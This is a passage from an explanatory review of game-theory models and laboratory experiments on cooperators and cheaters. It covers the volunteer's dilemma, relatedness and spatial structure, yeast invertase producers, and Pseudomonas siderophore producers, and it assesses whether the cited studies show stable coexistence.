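The formula applies whether every animal stays silent with probability q or a share q of the population never calls. When the cost is a fifth of the benefit, it gives these figures:

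| Group size | Share that does not volunteer | Chance that nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 4 | 58% | 12% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |
| 50 | 97% | 19% |

Cheaters go from a minority to a majority when the group grows from three players to four, even though the cost and benefit stay the same. The good also becomes less likely to be produced as the group grows, because having more players does not make up for each player's lower chance of volunteering.

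Everyone in the stable mixture earns b − c on average, whatever the group's size. If the animals took turns instead, each would bear only its share of the cost and earn b − c/N. Florida scrub jays do something like this, alternating their watches with little overlap. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* points out that, without such coordination, the alarm is more reliable when failure is more harmful. In a group of ten, the chance that nobody calls falls from 17% to about 4% if the cost drops from a fifth of the benefit to a twentieth.

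### When one volunteer is not enough

If a good requires several contributors, a stable mixture can coexist with a second possible ending in which everyone cheats. Suppose a group of three needs two cooperators. A contribution makes a difference only if exactly one of the other two members contributes, which happens with probability 2x(1 − x). Setting this equal to c/b gives two balance points:

x = 1/2 ± 1/2 × √(1 − 2c/b).

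When c/b is 0.2, the two equilibria are at 11% and 89% cooperators. A population that starts with more than 11% cooperators settles at 89%, leaving 11% cheaters. One that starts with fewer loses all its cooperators, because cooperators seldom find the partner they need.

The stable share of cheaters rises gradually with the cost, reaching 50% when c is half of b. If the cost rises further, both balance points disappear and cheaters take over. Lowering the cost again does not bring cooperators back, because a few cooperators cannot invade a population of cheaters.

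The insect-killing bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* faces such a threshold. It can invade an insect only if the bacteria the insect swallows carry enough toxin between them to perforate its gut, and extra toxin brings no further benefit. The toxin can make up 35% of a cell's dry mass. In the model in *Crystal toxins and the volunteer's dilemma in bacteria* (Patel, Raymond and colleagues, 2019), cheaters, which make no toxin, lose relative fitness as they become more common, because more of their groups fail to get through the gut. At any given share of cheaters, they do better when each insect swallows more bacteria, since a larger group is more likely to include enough producers. In very large groups, infection is almost certain, and the cheaters' fitness advantage is nearly equal to the fitness producers lose by making toxin.

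### Goods that producers partly keep

A producer can also survive among cheaters by keeping some of what it makes. Yeast cells, for example, capture a little of the glucose they release before it drifts away. Lerch, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *How public can public goods be?*, modelled bacteria that make a nutrient in well-mixed water, where every cell has the same access to whatever leaks out. A producer keeps a fraction α of each unit it makes and pays a cost γ, measured in the same units of growth. Compared with a mutant that makes nothing, its growth rate differs by

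(α − γ) × rate of production.

The leaked nutrient does not affect this difference because both strains take it up equally well. If making one unit reduces growth as much as 0.2 units would increase it, a producer that keeps 30% of what it makes outcompetes the mutant, and one that keeps 10% loses. As long as the producers keep producing, one strain disappears, so keeping part of the good can protect producers but does not create a stable mixture.

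The Black Queen hypothesis predicts that producers and non-producers will coexist when a useful product inevitably leaks out of the cells that make it. Mutants that lose the ability to make the product save resources and use what their neighbours leak. As these mutants spread, the product becomes scarce, and the portion that producers keep becomes valuable enough to give them the advantage. This negative frequency dependence maintains both types.

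This coexistence was less common in Lerch and colleagues' models than in earlier ones, which did not track the nutrient in the water and assumed that more producers meant more of it for everyone. When Lerch and colleagues tracked it, successful producers sometimes became so numerous that they left too little of it for non-producers. The team also modelled marine bacteria that need both nitrogen and iron. A strain that made a fully public siderophore could still exclude non-producers if it gained enough from nitrogen that it partly kept for itself.

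Enzyme producers compete with producers that make less enzyme as well as with cheaters that make none. In the model in *Coexisting with cheaters*, when producers lived without cheaters, selection always favoured mutants that made slightly less enzyme, until the population died out. Adding a cheater species prevented this, because competition from it forced the producers to keep making enough enzyme for both. The cheaters did not take over because they could grow only as fast as the digested food diffused to them.

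### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

So far, cooperators have benefited only from what reaches them personally. But a gene for cooperation can also spread by helping other individuals that carry it. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping if

rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives r as 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane reportedly joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins.

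On the private road, a payment of 100 euros costs the household 70 euros after its own saving and saves the other nine households a total of 270 euros. If similar payoffs determined reproduction, cooperation would spread when r exceeded 70/270, or about 0.26, so full siblings would cooperate but cousins would not. Cheaters and cooperators would still not coexist stably, because relatedness in a linear game changes the size and direction of the cheaters' advantage but does not make it depend on how common they are.

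In the volunteer's dilemma, relatedness shifts the mixture instead. Archetti's formula becomes

q = (c / (b[1 + r(N − 1)]))^(1/(N−1)).

For ten full siblings, with c/b still 0.2, the share that does not volunteer falls from 84% to 69%, which lowers the chance that nobody volunteers from 17% to 2.5%.

When a shared good works only above a threshold, grouping like with like can either hurt or help cheaters. In the model of Patel and colleagues, grouping reduced cheaters' relative fitness when each insect swallowed five bacteria. When each swallowed ten and cooperators were not too common, moderate grouping helped cheaters. Some groups then had more toxin than they needed, so they could include cheaters and still reach the threshold, while cooperators in other groups made toxin but never reached it.

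### When neighbours are relatives and competitors

Individuals that stay near their birthplace tend to live among relatives, which should help cooperators. Doebeli and Hauert illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma on a grid, where a cooperator pays c for each of its n neighbours and gains b from each neighbour that cooperates. When cooperators are rare, each has about one cooperating neighbour, so they can spread if b > nc, which is Hamilton's rule with r = 1/n. Nowak gives a similar rule for networks, in which b/c must exceed the average number of neighbours.

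But relatives that stay close together also compete for the same space. If a cooperator helps its sister raise an extra offspring, that offspring may take the place of one of the cooperator's own. In 1992, David Wilson and colleagues and, separately, Peter Taylor found that the benefit of helping relatives and the harm of competing with them could cancel out exactly, so that cooperation evolves no more easily than in a well-mixed population. This may happen in fig wasps, where intense local competition can prevent cooperation even between close relatives.

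Whether competition between relatives cancels the benefit of helping them depends on when individuals compete. If individuals help relatives near home and the offspring then disperse widely, the extra offspring mostly displace strangers. Empty sites also weaken this competition, because a helped neighbour can expand without pushing out another cooperator.

### Why spatial structure can increase cheating

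Limited dispersal can even reduce the share of cooperators, as it often does in the snowdrift game on a grid. In Hauert and Doebeli's 2004 simulations, cooperators were more common than in a well-mixed population when the cost of cooperating was low, but less common when it was moderate or high. The result held for different numbers of neighbours and different rules for replacing individuals.

In the snowdrift game with b = 4 and c = 3, 60% of a well-mixed population cheats. If each player instead interacts with four fixed neighbours, a cooperator on a straight border between cooperators and cheaters has three cooperating neighbours and one cheating neighbour, and earns 8.5 in total. The cheater opposite touches only one cooperator and earns 4, so cooperators advance. But they advance unevenly, which makes the border ragged. A cheater in a notch may touch three cooperators and earn 12, while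 each of those cooperators can earn at most 8.5, so cheaters spread back through the gaps.

In an EvoLudo simulation of the snowdrift game, a broad stripe of cooperators grows branches into the cheaters' territory. Cheaters then invade between the branches until only thin branches of cooperators are left. These can survive because a cooperator gains something even when it clears the snow alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, thin branches die off because a cooperator surrounded by cheaters loses in every interaction.

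### A model in which structure decides between all three endings

Spatial structure also affects who receives the good. If the good spreads far from its producers, free riders can benefit, as *Pattern Formation in a Spatial Public Goods Dilemma* notes. A biofilm, a layer of cells held together by slime they secrete, slows this spread and so makes the good partly private.

*Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems* (Lynn, De Leenheer and Dalziel, 2025) modelled bacteria in a vessel with a constant inflow of food and outflow of liquid. Cooperators make a protein-digesting enzyme and can build a biofilm on the wall. Cheaters make neither and live only in the liquid. Without a biofilm, the cheaters outcompeted the cooperators, and both died out once no enzyme was left.

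To see how often a biofilm prevented this, Lynn and colleagues varied the conditions at random, keeping only cases in which cooperators survived in both the liquid and the biofilm when there were no cheaters. After they added cheaters, both types coexisted in 74.2% of simulations, cheaters died out in 13.1%, and the whole population collapsed in 0.056%. Most of the rest ended in other ways, such as cooperators surviving in the biofilm while the liquid washed clear of cells.

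Collapse happened when the biofilm stayed too small, for example because cells seldom stuck to the wall or came off it quickly. Collapse was also more likely when the population started with many cheaters and few cooperators. Cheaters died out when food was so scarce that cells could not sustain themselves in the liquid. Cooperators persisted there only because new ones kept arriving from the biofilm. The numbers of both types sometimes rose and fell in regular cycles under conditions between those for exclusion and those for steady coexistence.

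The low rate of collapse depends on the assumption that cheaters cannot live in the biofilm, which gives cooperators a refuge. A cheater that could settle there would have access to the enzyme it retains. The percentages also depend on the range of conditions Lynn and colleagues chose to test, so they do not estimate how often each outcome occurs in nature.

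## Yeast experiments on invertase cheaters

Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, meets both conditions for a stable mixture when it feeds on table sugar: the benefit levels off, and a lone producer still gains something. Biologists have nevertheless described the interaction between yeast that makes invertase and yeast that doesn't as a prisoner's dilemma, a snowdrift game, and a case where some cheating makes the whole population larger. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they grew the cells.

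### Where the sugar goes

Yeast absorbs sucrose (table sugar) much less easily than glucose and fructose. Invertase splits sucrose into these two simpler sugars in the narrow gap between the cell's membrane and its outer wall. The enzyme mostly stays in that gap, but the glucose and fructose pass through the wall, and most of them drift away before the cell can absorb them. Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) estimated in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast* that about 99% escapes. A producer gets first use of the remaining 1%, while the sugar that escapes is available to every cell nearby.

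Making the enzyme reduces fitness only slightly, though estimates vary. MacLean and colleagues grew producers and non-producers together on scarce glucose without sucrose, so the producers gained nothing from secreting invertase. The non-producers had a 4% fitness advantage. *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast* reports a fitness reduction of 0.35% from making the enzyme, measured under different conditions.

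### A prisoner's dilemma on plates

*The Prisoner's Dilemma and polymorphism in yeast SUC genes* (Greig and Travisano, 2004) reports competitions on plates, at different cell densities, between two yeast strains that were identical except that one had its invertase gene, SUC2, deleted. The non-producers won on dense plates, but the producers did better on sparse plates, where non-producers were too far from the cells that released sugar.

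Greig and Travisano used density as a measure of how much the cells interacted. At high density, cheaters did better than cooperators, which looked like a prisoner's dilemma. But in a prisoner's dilemma, cheaters do better whatever their share of the population, so testing for one requires varying their starting share as well as the density.

They also proposed that selection for cheating explains why invertase genes vary among yeasts in nature. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, later examined 110 strains from natural habitats and found that all of them made invertase. Invertase cheaters are useful for testing theory, but they may be mostly a laboratory creation and therefore a poor guide to wild yeast.

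### Invasion from both sides

Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden varied the starting proportions of cooperators and cheaters. The cooperator strain had a working SUC2 gene, which the cheater strain lacked, and the two glowed in different colours so that a machine could count them. The cooperator also couldn't make histidine, an amino acid that the cheater could make. The team could slow only the cooperators by supplying less histidine, which in effect made cooperating a greater disadvantage.

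They grew mixtures of the two strains in shaken liquid containing sucrose, and each day they moved a small sample into fresh medium. Shaking kept either strain from forming clusters. Cheaters and cooperators each increased in share when they were rare. Cultures that started with very different proportions of the two converged on the same mixture, with about 30% cooperators.

This evidence for stable coexistence is about as direct as possible, since it includes both mutual invasion and convergence. When the two types coexisted, cheaters made up about 70% of the cells. Cooperators became even rarer when the team made cooperation slow their growth more or added glucose to the medium.

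### Why the mixture is stable

The team explained the result with a simple model. Each cooperator makes one unit of sugar, keeps a fraction ε and loses the rest, which all cells share equally. If f is the proportion of cells that cooperate, a cheater gets f(1 − ε) and a cooperator gets ε + f(1 − ε) − c, where c is the burden of cooperating.

If growth were proportional to sugar, cooperators' growth advantage would be ε − c, however common they were. One type would always replace the other, as in Lerch and colleagues' model of leaky bacteria. Cooperators would win if the cost were below 1%, and cheaters would win if it were above.

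But the benefit of sugar levels off, which the team represented by raising the amount of sugar to a power α of 0.15:

payoff of cheaters = [f(1 − ε)]^α,

payoff of cooperators = [ε + f(1 − ε)]^α − c.

With ε = 0.01, a lone cooperator among cheaters gets 0.01^0.15 − c, or about 0.50 − c, because 1% of the sugar supports half the growth that the full amount would. The cheaters around it get almost nothing, so cooperators can invade if c is below 0.50. A lone cheater among cooperators gets 0.99^0.15, or about 0.9985, while the cooperators get 1 − c, so cheaters can invade if c is above 0.0015. The two types coexist when c is between these values. The 1% that a cooperator keeps adds over 300 times as much growth among cheaters as among other cooperators.

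Setting the two payoffs equal gives the cost that would produce any particular mixture:

| Cooperators | Cheaters | Cost c |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.0027 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.0042 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.0103 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.055 |

Cheaters and cooperators can coexist over a wide range of costs, but cheaters are the minority only at the lowest costs in that range. Cooperators make up less than 1% of the population over about nine tenths of it. Small differences in cost can also greatly change the share of cooperators. If the two measured costs of invertase are treated as rough values of c, cooperators make up 37% of the population at a cost of 0.35% and less than 2% at a cost of 4%.

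Added glucose has a similar effect because it feeds both types and makes the 1% of sugar that a cooperator keeps for itself less valuable. If the medium supplies a tenth as much sugar as a population of cooperators would release, we add 0.1 inside both brackets, and the highest cost at which cooperators can invade falls from 0.50 to about 0.010. Above that cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and cheaters take over.

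In *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) argue that the coexistence should never have seemed puzzling. The replicator equation assumes that two types would grow equally well if they didn't interact, but in sucrose a rare producer grows much better than a rare non-producer. They prefer the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model competing species, because these give each type its own growth rate when rare. In one of their examples, the interactions are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, but both types survive if the cooperators' own growth rate is more than 25% higher than the cheaters'. They would stop calling such types cooperators and cheaters.

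Their objection undermines the assumption that cheaters will take over wherever a useful product leaks out of the cell that made it. It is compatible with the 2009 model, which already includes the producers' advantage as ε.

### Wild-type yeast cheats too

The cooperators in these experiments adjust their invertase production to the sugar around them. Raj and Saini (2024) explain in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* that a little glucose or fructose raises the activity of the invertase gene to about eight times its resting level, but plenty of glucose shuts the gene down. A normal cell surrounded by producers has abundant glucose, so it stops making the enzyme and lives on what its neighbours release. Among non-producers it has little glucose and starts making the enzyme again.

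This switch comes close to the best reply in a snowdrift game. It is also a conditional form of cheating, and the mutant differs from the normal cell only in having lost the ability to do anything but cheat. Removing every mutant therefore wouldn't end free riding, because even a population of genetically identical yeast with no cheater strain can contain a good deal of it.

Producers also evolve. Raj and Saini mixed equal numbers of producers and non-producers in six cultures. After one day on sucrose, non-producers made up about 70% of the cells, but after 200 generations, producers made up about 70%. The evolved producers in all six cultures had extra copies of DNA regions containing genes for sugar transporters, which probably let them capture more of the sugar they released. In the 2009 model, a small increase in the sugar kept would be enough for such a shift. If cooperators make up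 30% of the population when they keep 1% of the sugar, keeping 2% would raise their share of the population to about 69%, with nothing else changed.

Cheaters may not have driven this change, because producers that evolved alone on sucrose improved about as much against the original non-producers. Lindsay, Holder and colleagues (2024) found in *Experimental evolution of yeast shows that public-goods upregulation can evolve* that strains making extra invertase also evolved, even under strong pressure from non-producers. A mixture that is stable for a few dozen generations can still shift as its strains evolve.

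### When the cells stay put

Hauert and Doebeli's 2004 simulations suggested that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in a snowdrift game, but Gore's *Games microbes play* reports that structure always helped cooperators in yeast. The results probably differ because the simulations fixed the payoff from each encounter, whereas the distance between yeast cells changes how much sugar each one gets. Sugar that escapes from one producer in a clump can feed the producer next to it. Clumped producers therefore keep a larger fraction of their sugar than they would apart, which amounts to raising ε in the model.

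Le Bec, Pouzet and colleagues (2024), in *Optogenetic spatial patterning of cooperation in yeast populations*, built a strain that makes invertase under blue light and very little in the dark. They projected patterns of light onto a layer of cells to create cooperator patches of different sizes. Cooperators benefited most from their own sugar in patches of intermediate size. In small patches the surrounding cheaters took too much of the glucose, and in large ones the cooperators competed with each other for sucrose. Most of the cooperation happened along the patch borders, where unused sucrose could reach the producers from the cheaters' side.

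Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, used a richer medium in which non-producers could grow by themselves, and added a drug that slowed only the producers. In shaken liquid, the producers' share fell whatever its starting value, even though producers grew faster than non-producers when each strain grew alone. The invertase gene was the same as in the earlier experiments, but the new conditions made the interaction a prisoner's dilemma.

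Van Dyken and colleagues then put drops of the mixture on solid medium and let the colonies spread. The producers' share fell at first, as it had in liquid, and then recovered. Only a few cells at the edge of a colony start each new stretch of growth, so by chance the edge broke up into sectors containing one type each. Sectors of producers grew outwards faster and widened, narrowing the sectors next to them. When they replaced sucrose with glucose, the producers no longer gained, so their success depended on invertase. It also depended on open space, and would end once the colony stopped spreading.

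### When a mixture outgrows pure cooperators

In the standard snowdrift game, a population does best if everyone cooperates. MacLean and colleagues found an exception when they spread producers and non-producers on sucrose plates in different proportions and counted the cells once the sugar had run out. The largest populations came from mixtures. Alone, non-producers grew more slowly than producers (0.46 versus 0.56 doublings an hour), so the mixtures didn't do better because non-producers were faster growers.

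MacLean and colleagues used a detailed model of yeast metabolism to trace the effect to waste. When every cell makes invertase, glucose becomes abundant, and yeast turns abundant glucose into new cells inefficiently. Replacing some producers with non-producers makes the glucose supply smaller but longer-lasting, so each gram of sugar yields more cells. Producers also waste resources by making invertase after the sucrose is gone, because they respond to low glucose regardless of how much sucrose is left.

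In the model, mixtures did better than pure populations only when both kinds of waste and some spatial structure were present. Two experiments supported this. The effect disappeared at very low sucrose levels, where yeast uses glucose efficiently anyway, and in vigorously shaken flasks.

This is unusual because, in the two-player game, a few cheaters entering a population of cooperators raise the average payoff only if S + T is greater than 2R. In the snowdrift game, S + T equals 2R (both are 2b − c), so the first few cheaters do almost no harm, but larger numbers do more. For the yeast on the plates, S + T was greater than 2R because producers gained less from each other than the standard game assumes.

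Selection would not necessarily lead to the most productive mixture of producers and non-producers. Non-producers lost their advantage as they became common, and MacLean and colleagues estimated from fitted curves that producers would settle at 38% of the population on well-mixed plates and 46% on more structured ones. Their model predicted that these mixtures would outgrow pure producers but fall short of the best possible mixture. In *Cheating yeast help group*, Gore told Arnold that the ratio won't last if the two types grow at different rates, however well the population is doing. Sanchez and Gore found in 2013 that population size can also affect the ratio.

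### Density and a different kind of cheating

In *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026) also studied density, which Greig and Travisano had varied in 2004, but they used another yeast and another public good. Each day they let a culture stand for seven minutes and transferred only a little liquid from the bottom of the tube, so cells had to sink to be transferred. One strain, called Snowflake, forms clusters that sink four to five times faster than single cells but grow more slowly. The cheater strain grows faster as single cells and reaches the bottom by sticking to Snowflake clusters.

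Zorrilla González and Travisano set the cultures to full, three-quarter, half or quarter density just before the cells settled, and repeated this for 15 days, or about 60 generations. Cheaters sank less successfully in thinner cultures because they met fewer clusters to attach to. Their share declined at every density, and faster at lower ones. By the study's regression, the ratio of cheaters to Snowflakes would fall about ten times further over the 15 days at quarter density than at full density.

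The study describes the outcome in the dense cultures as coexistence, but the counts don't support that strong a claim. Its equilibrium shares come from extending fitted curves beyond the end of the experiment, and Zorrilla González and Travisano themselves call them heuristic. The result is good evidence that density affects how quickly the cheaters' share falls, but it doesn't establish that the fall would ever stop, because all the cultures began with the same mix of strains and nobody tested whether cheaters could increase when rare.

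## Laboratory experiments on siderophore cheaters in Pseudomonas

A yeast cell that makes invertase keeps about 1% of the sugar it releases, which can be enough for it to survive among cheaters when it grows on sucrose. *Pseudomonas* bacteria secrete their siderophores into the surroundings, and in shaken liquid a producer may benefit no more from them than its neighbours do. Cheaters can then take over, and much of the research on these bacteria has therefore examined what stops cheaters from doing so.

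### How a mutant uses siderophores it cannot make

Many enzymes need iron. Soil and water contain plenty of it, but where there is oxygen and the pH is neutral, most of it is in compounds that don't dissolve. *Iron acquisition strategies in pseudomonads* (Kümmerli, 2022) describes how *Pseudomonas* bacteria obtain it. Their main siderophore is pyoverdine, a yellow-green molecule that they build from amino acids and secrete. Once pyoverdine has bound iron, the transporter FpvA in the outer membrane recognises it and takes it in. The bacteria can reuse pyoverdine molecules.

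Different genes control the production and uptake of pyoverdine, so a mutation can stop a cell from making it without damaging the receptor FpvA. The mutant can still take up iron bound by its neighbours' pyoverdine. On agar plates, mutant colonies are white and producer colonies are green, so researchers can count the two types by eye.

Some siderophores are harder to exploit than others. In *Genetic architecture constrains exploitation of siderophore cooperation in the bacterium Burkholderia cenocepacia*, Sathe, Mathew and colleagues (2019) studied ornibactin, the species' main siderophore. Mutants that couldn't make ornibactin couldn't use other cells' ornibactin either, because the genes for making it and taking it up are linked.

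### Relatedness and the scale of competition

In 2004 Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling tested when selection favours pyoverdine producers. They first confirmed that their non-producing *P. aeruginosa* mutant was a cheater. It outgrew the producer strain when iron was plentiful, so making pyoverdine slows growth. When iron was scarce, cultures with producers became denser than cultures without them, and the mutant grew better with producers than alone.

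In the main experiment, each population occupied 12 tubes and began with equal numbers of producers and mutants. In the high-relatedness treatment, each tube started from a single clone, so it contained only producers or only mutants. In the low-relatedness treatment, each tube started from two clones, which in the first round were always one producer and one mutant.

After a day's growth, or about seven generations, the researchers chose the founders of the next set of tubes. Under global competition, they pooled all 12 tubes and picked colonies at random, so tubes with more cells supplied more founders. Under local competition, every tube supplied the same number. They made six transfers.

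Suppose a tube of producers grows three times as many cells as a tube of mutants. If an experimenter pools six tubes of each, 75% of the colonies are producers. If the experimenter instead takes the same number of colonies from every tube, producers stay at 50% no matter how much better they grow.

The producers' share increased only when relatedness was high and competition was global. When relatedness was high but competition was local, it didn't change significantly. When relatedness was low, it fell under both kinds of competition, because mutants outgrew producers inside the mixed tubes. Relatedness, the scale of competition and the interaction between them explained 94% of the variation in the producers' share. These results are good evidence for the theory that competition between relatives can cancel the benefit of helping them.

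All populations started with 50% cheaters, so the experiment shows which type became more common from there but not whether any mixture would have been stable.

### When cheaters' advantage shrinks

Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2007) asked in *Frequency Dependence and Cooperation* why cheaters should do worse relative to producers as cheaters become common. In the simplest models they don't, because a shortage of siderophores harms both equally. Ross-Gillespie and colleagues identified two exceptions, only one of which can produce a stable mixture of cheaters and producers.

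One exception arises because cultures with many cheaters stop growing sooner, which gives cheaters less time to pull ahead. If producers grow at a rate of 1 and cheaters at a rate of 1 + b, and growth lasts for a time T, the cheaters' relative fitness is

v = e^(bT).

With b = 0.1, this is 2.7 if growth lasts for 10 units of time and 1.65 if it lasts for 5. But it stays above one if cheaters grow even slightly faster, so they still take over.

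The other exception arises when producers have better access to siderophores than cheaters do. Let r be the weight of a cell's own type in its supply, because it recaptures some of its own siderophores or lives among its clone mates. The rest of its supply depends on the population average. In Ross-Gillespie and colleagues' numerical example, growth is proportional to the supply of siderophores, and making them halves a cell's growth. If a share p of the population cheats, then

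v = 2(1 − r)(1 − p) / [r + (1 − r)(1 − p)].

When r is 0, cheaters have a relative fitness of 2 at every frequency and take over. When r is 0.25, their relative fitness falls from 1.5 when they are rare to 1 when they make up two thirds of the population, so the mixture is stable at that frequency. When r is 0.4, the mixture is stable with one third cheaters, and when r is 0.5 or more, cheaters can't invade.

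In Lerch and colleagues' model, by contrast, keeping part of the good led to one type replacing the other, because producers lose a fixed amount of growth. In the model above, they lose a fraction of their growth, so they lose little when cheaters are common and everyone grows slowly.

Ross-Gillespie and colleagues tested the effect of growth time in shaken, iron-poor liquid, which kept relatedness (r) low. They used three pairs of producers and cheaters and varied the starting ratio from one cheater per 1,000 producers to 100 cheaters per producer. In all three pairs, cheaters had lower relative fitness when they started more common. Cultures that started with the most cheaters ended up about a tenth as dense as those that started with the fewest. When the team stopped one pair's cultures after six hours instead of 24, the cheaters' fitness depended less on their starting share, as the model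 predicts.

In two of the three pairs, cheaters did at least as well as producers even when they were common. Ross-Gillespie and colleagues therefore expected cheaters to take over eventually if there was little competition between groups. They counted at least 12 studies, covering seven microbial species, in which cheaters did worse as they became more common, but this decline alone doesn't make a mixture stable.

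In the remaining pair, when cheaters were common, they did worse than producers. A shorter growth period can't explain this, because it could shrink the cheaters' lead but not put them behind. The mutant in this pair came from ultraviolet treatment of a strain that couldn't make the amino acid methionine, so it differed from the producer in more than pyoverdine, and some other defect may have put it at a disadvantage.

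*Density dependence and cooperation* (2009) reports that strains making less of the siderophore had the highest relative fitness in dense populations, where they were physically closer to other producers. Greig and Travisano had seen the same pattern in yeast.

### Thick media and compost

Also in 2009, Kümmerli and colleagues tested whether a thicker medium would protect producers. *Bacterial cooperation in the wild and in the clinic* reports that it stopped the mutants from overwhelming the producers. Cells move less in a thick medium, so a producer's neighbours are more often its clone mates. Siderophores also spread more slowly, so a producer recaptures more of its own. Both effects raise r in the model, and the second amounts to partial privatisation.

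Luján, Gómez and Buckling (2015), in *Siderophore cooperation of the bacterium Pseudomonas fluorescens in soil*, grew a producer strain of *P. fluorescens* and a mutant that made no pyoverdine in sterilised compost, separately and together. After 30 days alone, producers were 3.2 times as dense as non-producers in acidic compost and 2.4 times as dense in neutral compost. When the two strains shared the compost, non-producers grew faster than they had alone and producers grew more slowly. Non-producers were therefore exploiting the producers, but when the two started in equal numbers, neither significantly outgrew the other.

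The team then varied the starting share of non-producers and let the mixtures grow for six days, either in tubes of still compost or in constantly shaken tubes of compost and water.

| Non-producers at the start | Still compost | Shaken compost and water |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Non-producers gained | Non-producers gained |
| 50% | No detectable difference | Non-producers gained |
| 99% | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

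Shaking allowed non-producers to invade from a higher starting share, as expected if the compost's structure had been protecting producers. Luján and colleagues caution that the added water may have had other effects.

They suggest that the two types may coexist stably in soil. But mutual invasion also requires producers to increase when rare, and the team couldn't detect any advantage for producers that started at 1%. The advantage may have been too small to detect with six tubes over six days, or selection for non-producers may have weakened as they spread without ever turning against them.

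*The effect of cheats on siderophore diversity in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* reports a longer experiment, with producers and cheaters grown together in wet compost through six weekly transfers. At the end, bacteria from still tubes could bind more iron per cell than those from shaken tubes. This supports the idea that spatial structure preserves siderophore production, but it doesn't show that the proportion of cheaters had stabilized.

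### How producers evolve among cheaters

Producers can also change in response to cheaters. A producer that evolves to make less pyoverdine may be defending itself against cheaters or becoming one. Experiments that transfer part of a mixed culture each day can't easily distinguish the two, because daily transfer itself favours cheating.

In *Adaptation to public goods cheats in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, O'Brien, Luján and colleagues (2017) kept six populations of producers with cheaters and six without, each spread across six tubes. In the first group, they added nine cheaters for every producer at the start of each round. After growth they pooled the tubes, killed the cheaters with an antibiotic that the producers resisted, and started each new tube from a single producer colony. Tubes in which producers had grown well supplied more of these colonies, so selection favoured producers that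 kept growing despite the cheaters. The experiment lasted about 190 generations.

When cheaters were present, producers that had evolved with cheaters were fitter than those that had evolved without them, but the two groups grew equally well alone. Both had evolved to make less pyoverdine, and the reduction was greater in the group exposed to cheaters.

A new type of colony appeared in five of the six exposed populations and replaced the original type in three. These bacteria made less pyoverdine and more pyocyanin, a toxin that also converts iron into a soluble form that cells can absorb without a siderophore. They had lost a stretch of DNA that included the gene for LasR. Losing LasR turns a cell into a cheater when it grows on casein, but here the strain that was adapting to cheaters lost it.

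Cheaters may be able to exploit pyocyanin too. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to cultures, producers and siderophore cheaters grew better, but the cheaters benefited more. The team suspects that pyocyanin takes few resources to make, so a cell would gain little by leaving it to others. In the three exposed populations where the new type hadn't taken over, the producers must have adapted in some other way, which the team didn't identify.

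The experiment shows that producers can adapt to a constant threat from cheaters. The team restored the cheaters' share to 90% every round and never let the cheaters evolve, so the experiment can't show whether the producers' adaptation would have reduced that share.

### Siderophores that a cheater cannot use

Another defence is to make a siderophore that doesn't fit the cheaters' transporter. *P. aeruginosa* has three broad types of pyoverdine. *The effect of cheats on siderophore diversity in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* showed that a cheater usually exploits only the type its parent strain made. In the same study, when two producers of different types grew together with a cheater derived from only one of them, the other producer won in all 12 cultures.

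In theory, this could keep several siderophore types in a population. A rare type would have few cheaters of its own, so it would spread until its cheaters became common too. But this didn't happen when the experimenters grew both producers and both cheaters together. In broth, the cheaters outcompeted both producers. On agar and in compost, one producer's lineage came to dominate whether or not cheaters were present. The two producers differed in other ways, and any advantage of being rare was too small to offset those differences.

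In 2016 Inglis and colleagues found three strains that coexisted in mixed cultures. A cheater outcompeted its parent, the parent outcompeted a producer of a different siderophore, and that producer outcompeted the cheater. Such a rock-paper-scissors cycle maintains all three strains only under certain conditions. *The effect of cheats on siderophore diversity in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* suggests that the strains in its experiments failed to coexist because their siderophores took a different amount of resources to make, or because producers kept a different proportion for themselves.

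A new siderophore type is also hard to evolve. Kümmerli points out that it takes at least two mutations, one that changes the molecule and one that changes the transporter to match. These are unlikely to happen together, so the first mutant probably makes a siderophore it can't use well.

*Siderophore synthetase-receptor gene coevolution reveals habitat- and pathogen-specific bacterial iron interaction networks* identified 188 kinds of pyoverdine and 94 groups of receptors in the genomes of 1,928 *Pseudomonas* strains. Cheating may have driven some of this variety, but bacterial toxins are another plausible cause. Some toxins enter cells through pyoverdine transporters, so a cell that changes its transporter may escape them.

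### Do laboratory conditions exaggerate cheating?

Harrison and colleagues found that nearly all published experiments on siderophore cheating used the same basic medium. Many researchers also add transferrin, a human protein that binds iron, so that bacteria struggle to grow without siderophores. Bacteria make more siderophores when iron is scarce, so cooperating uses more of their resources. *Community composition drives siderophore dynamics in multispecies bacterial communities* points out that, paradoxically, selection can therefore favour cheating most strongly where siderophores are most useful.

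Experiments support this concern. Dumas and Kümmerli, in *Cost of cooperation rules selection for cheats in bacterial metapopulations*, found that cheaters evolved readily when every patch of a population was short of iron. Brockhurst, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria*, found that supplying more resources raised the share of producers. They had predicted this because they expected cooperating to reduce fitness less when resources were more plentiful.

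Liquid media may exaggerate cheating. *Bacterial cooperation in the wild and in the clinic* notes that *P. aeruginosa* in the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis lives in sticky mucus, which probably slows the spread of siderophores.

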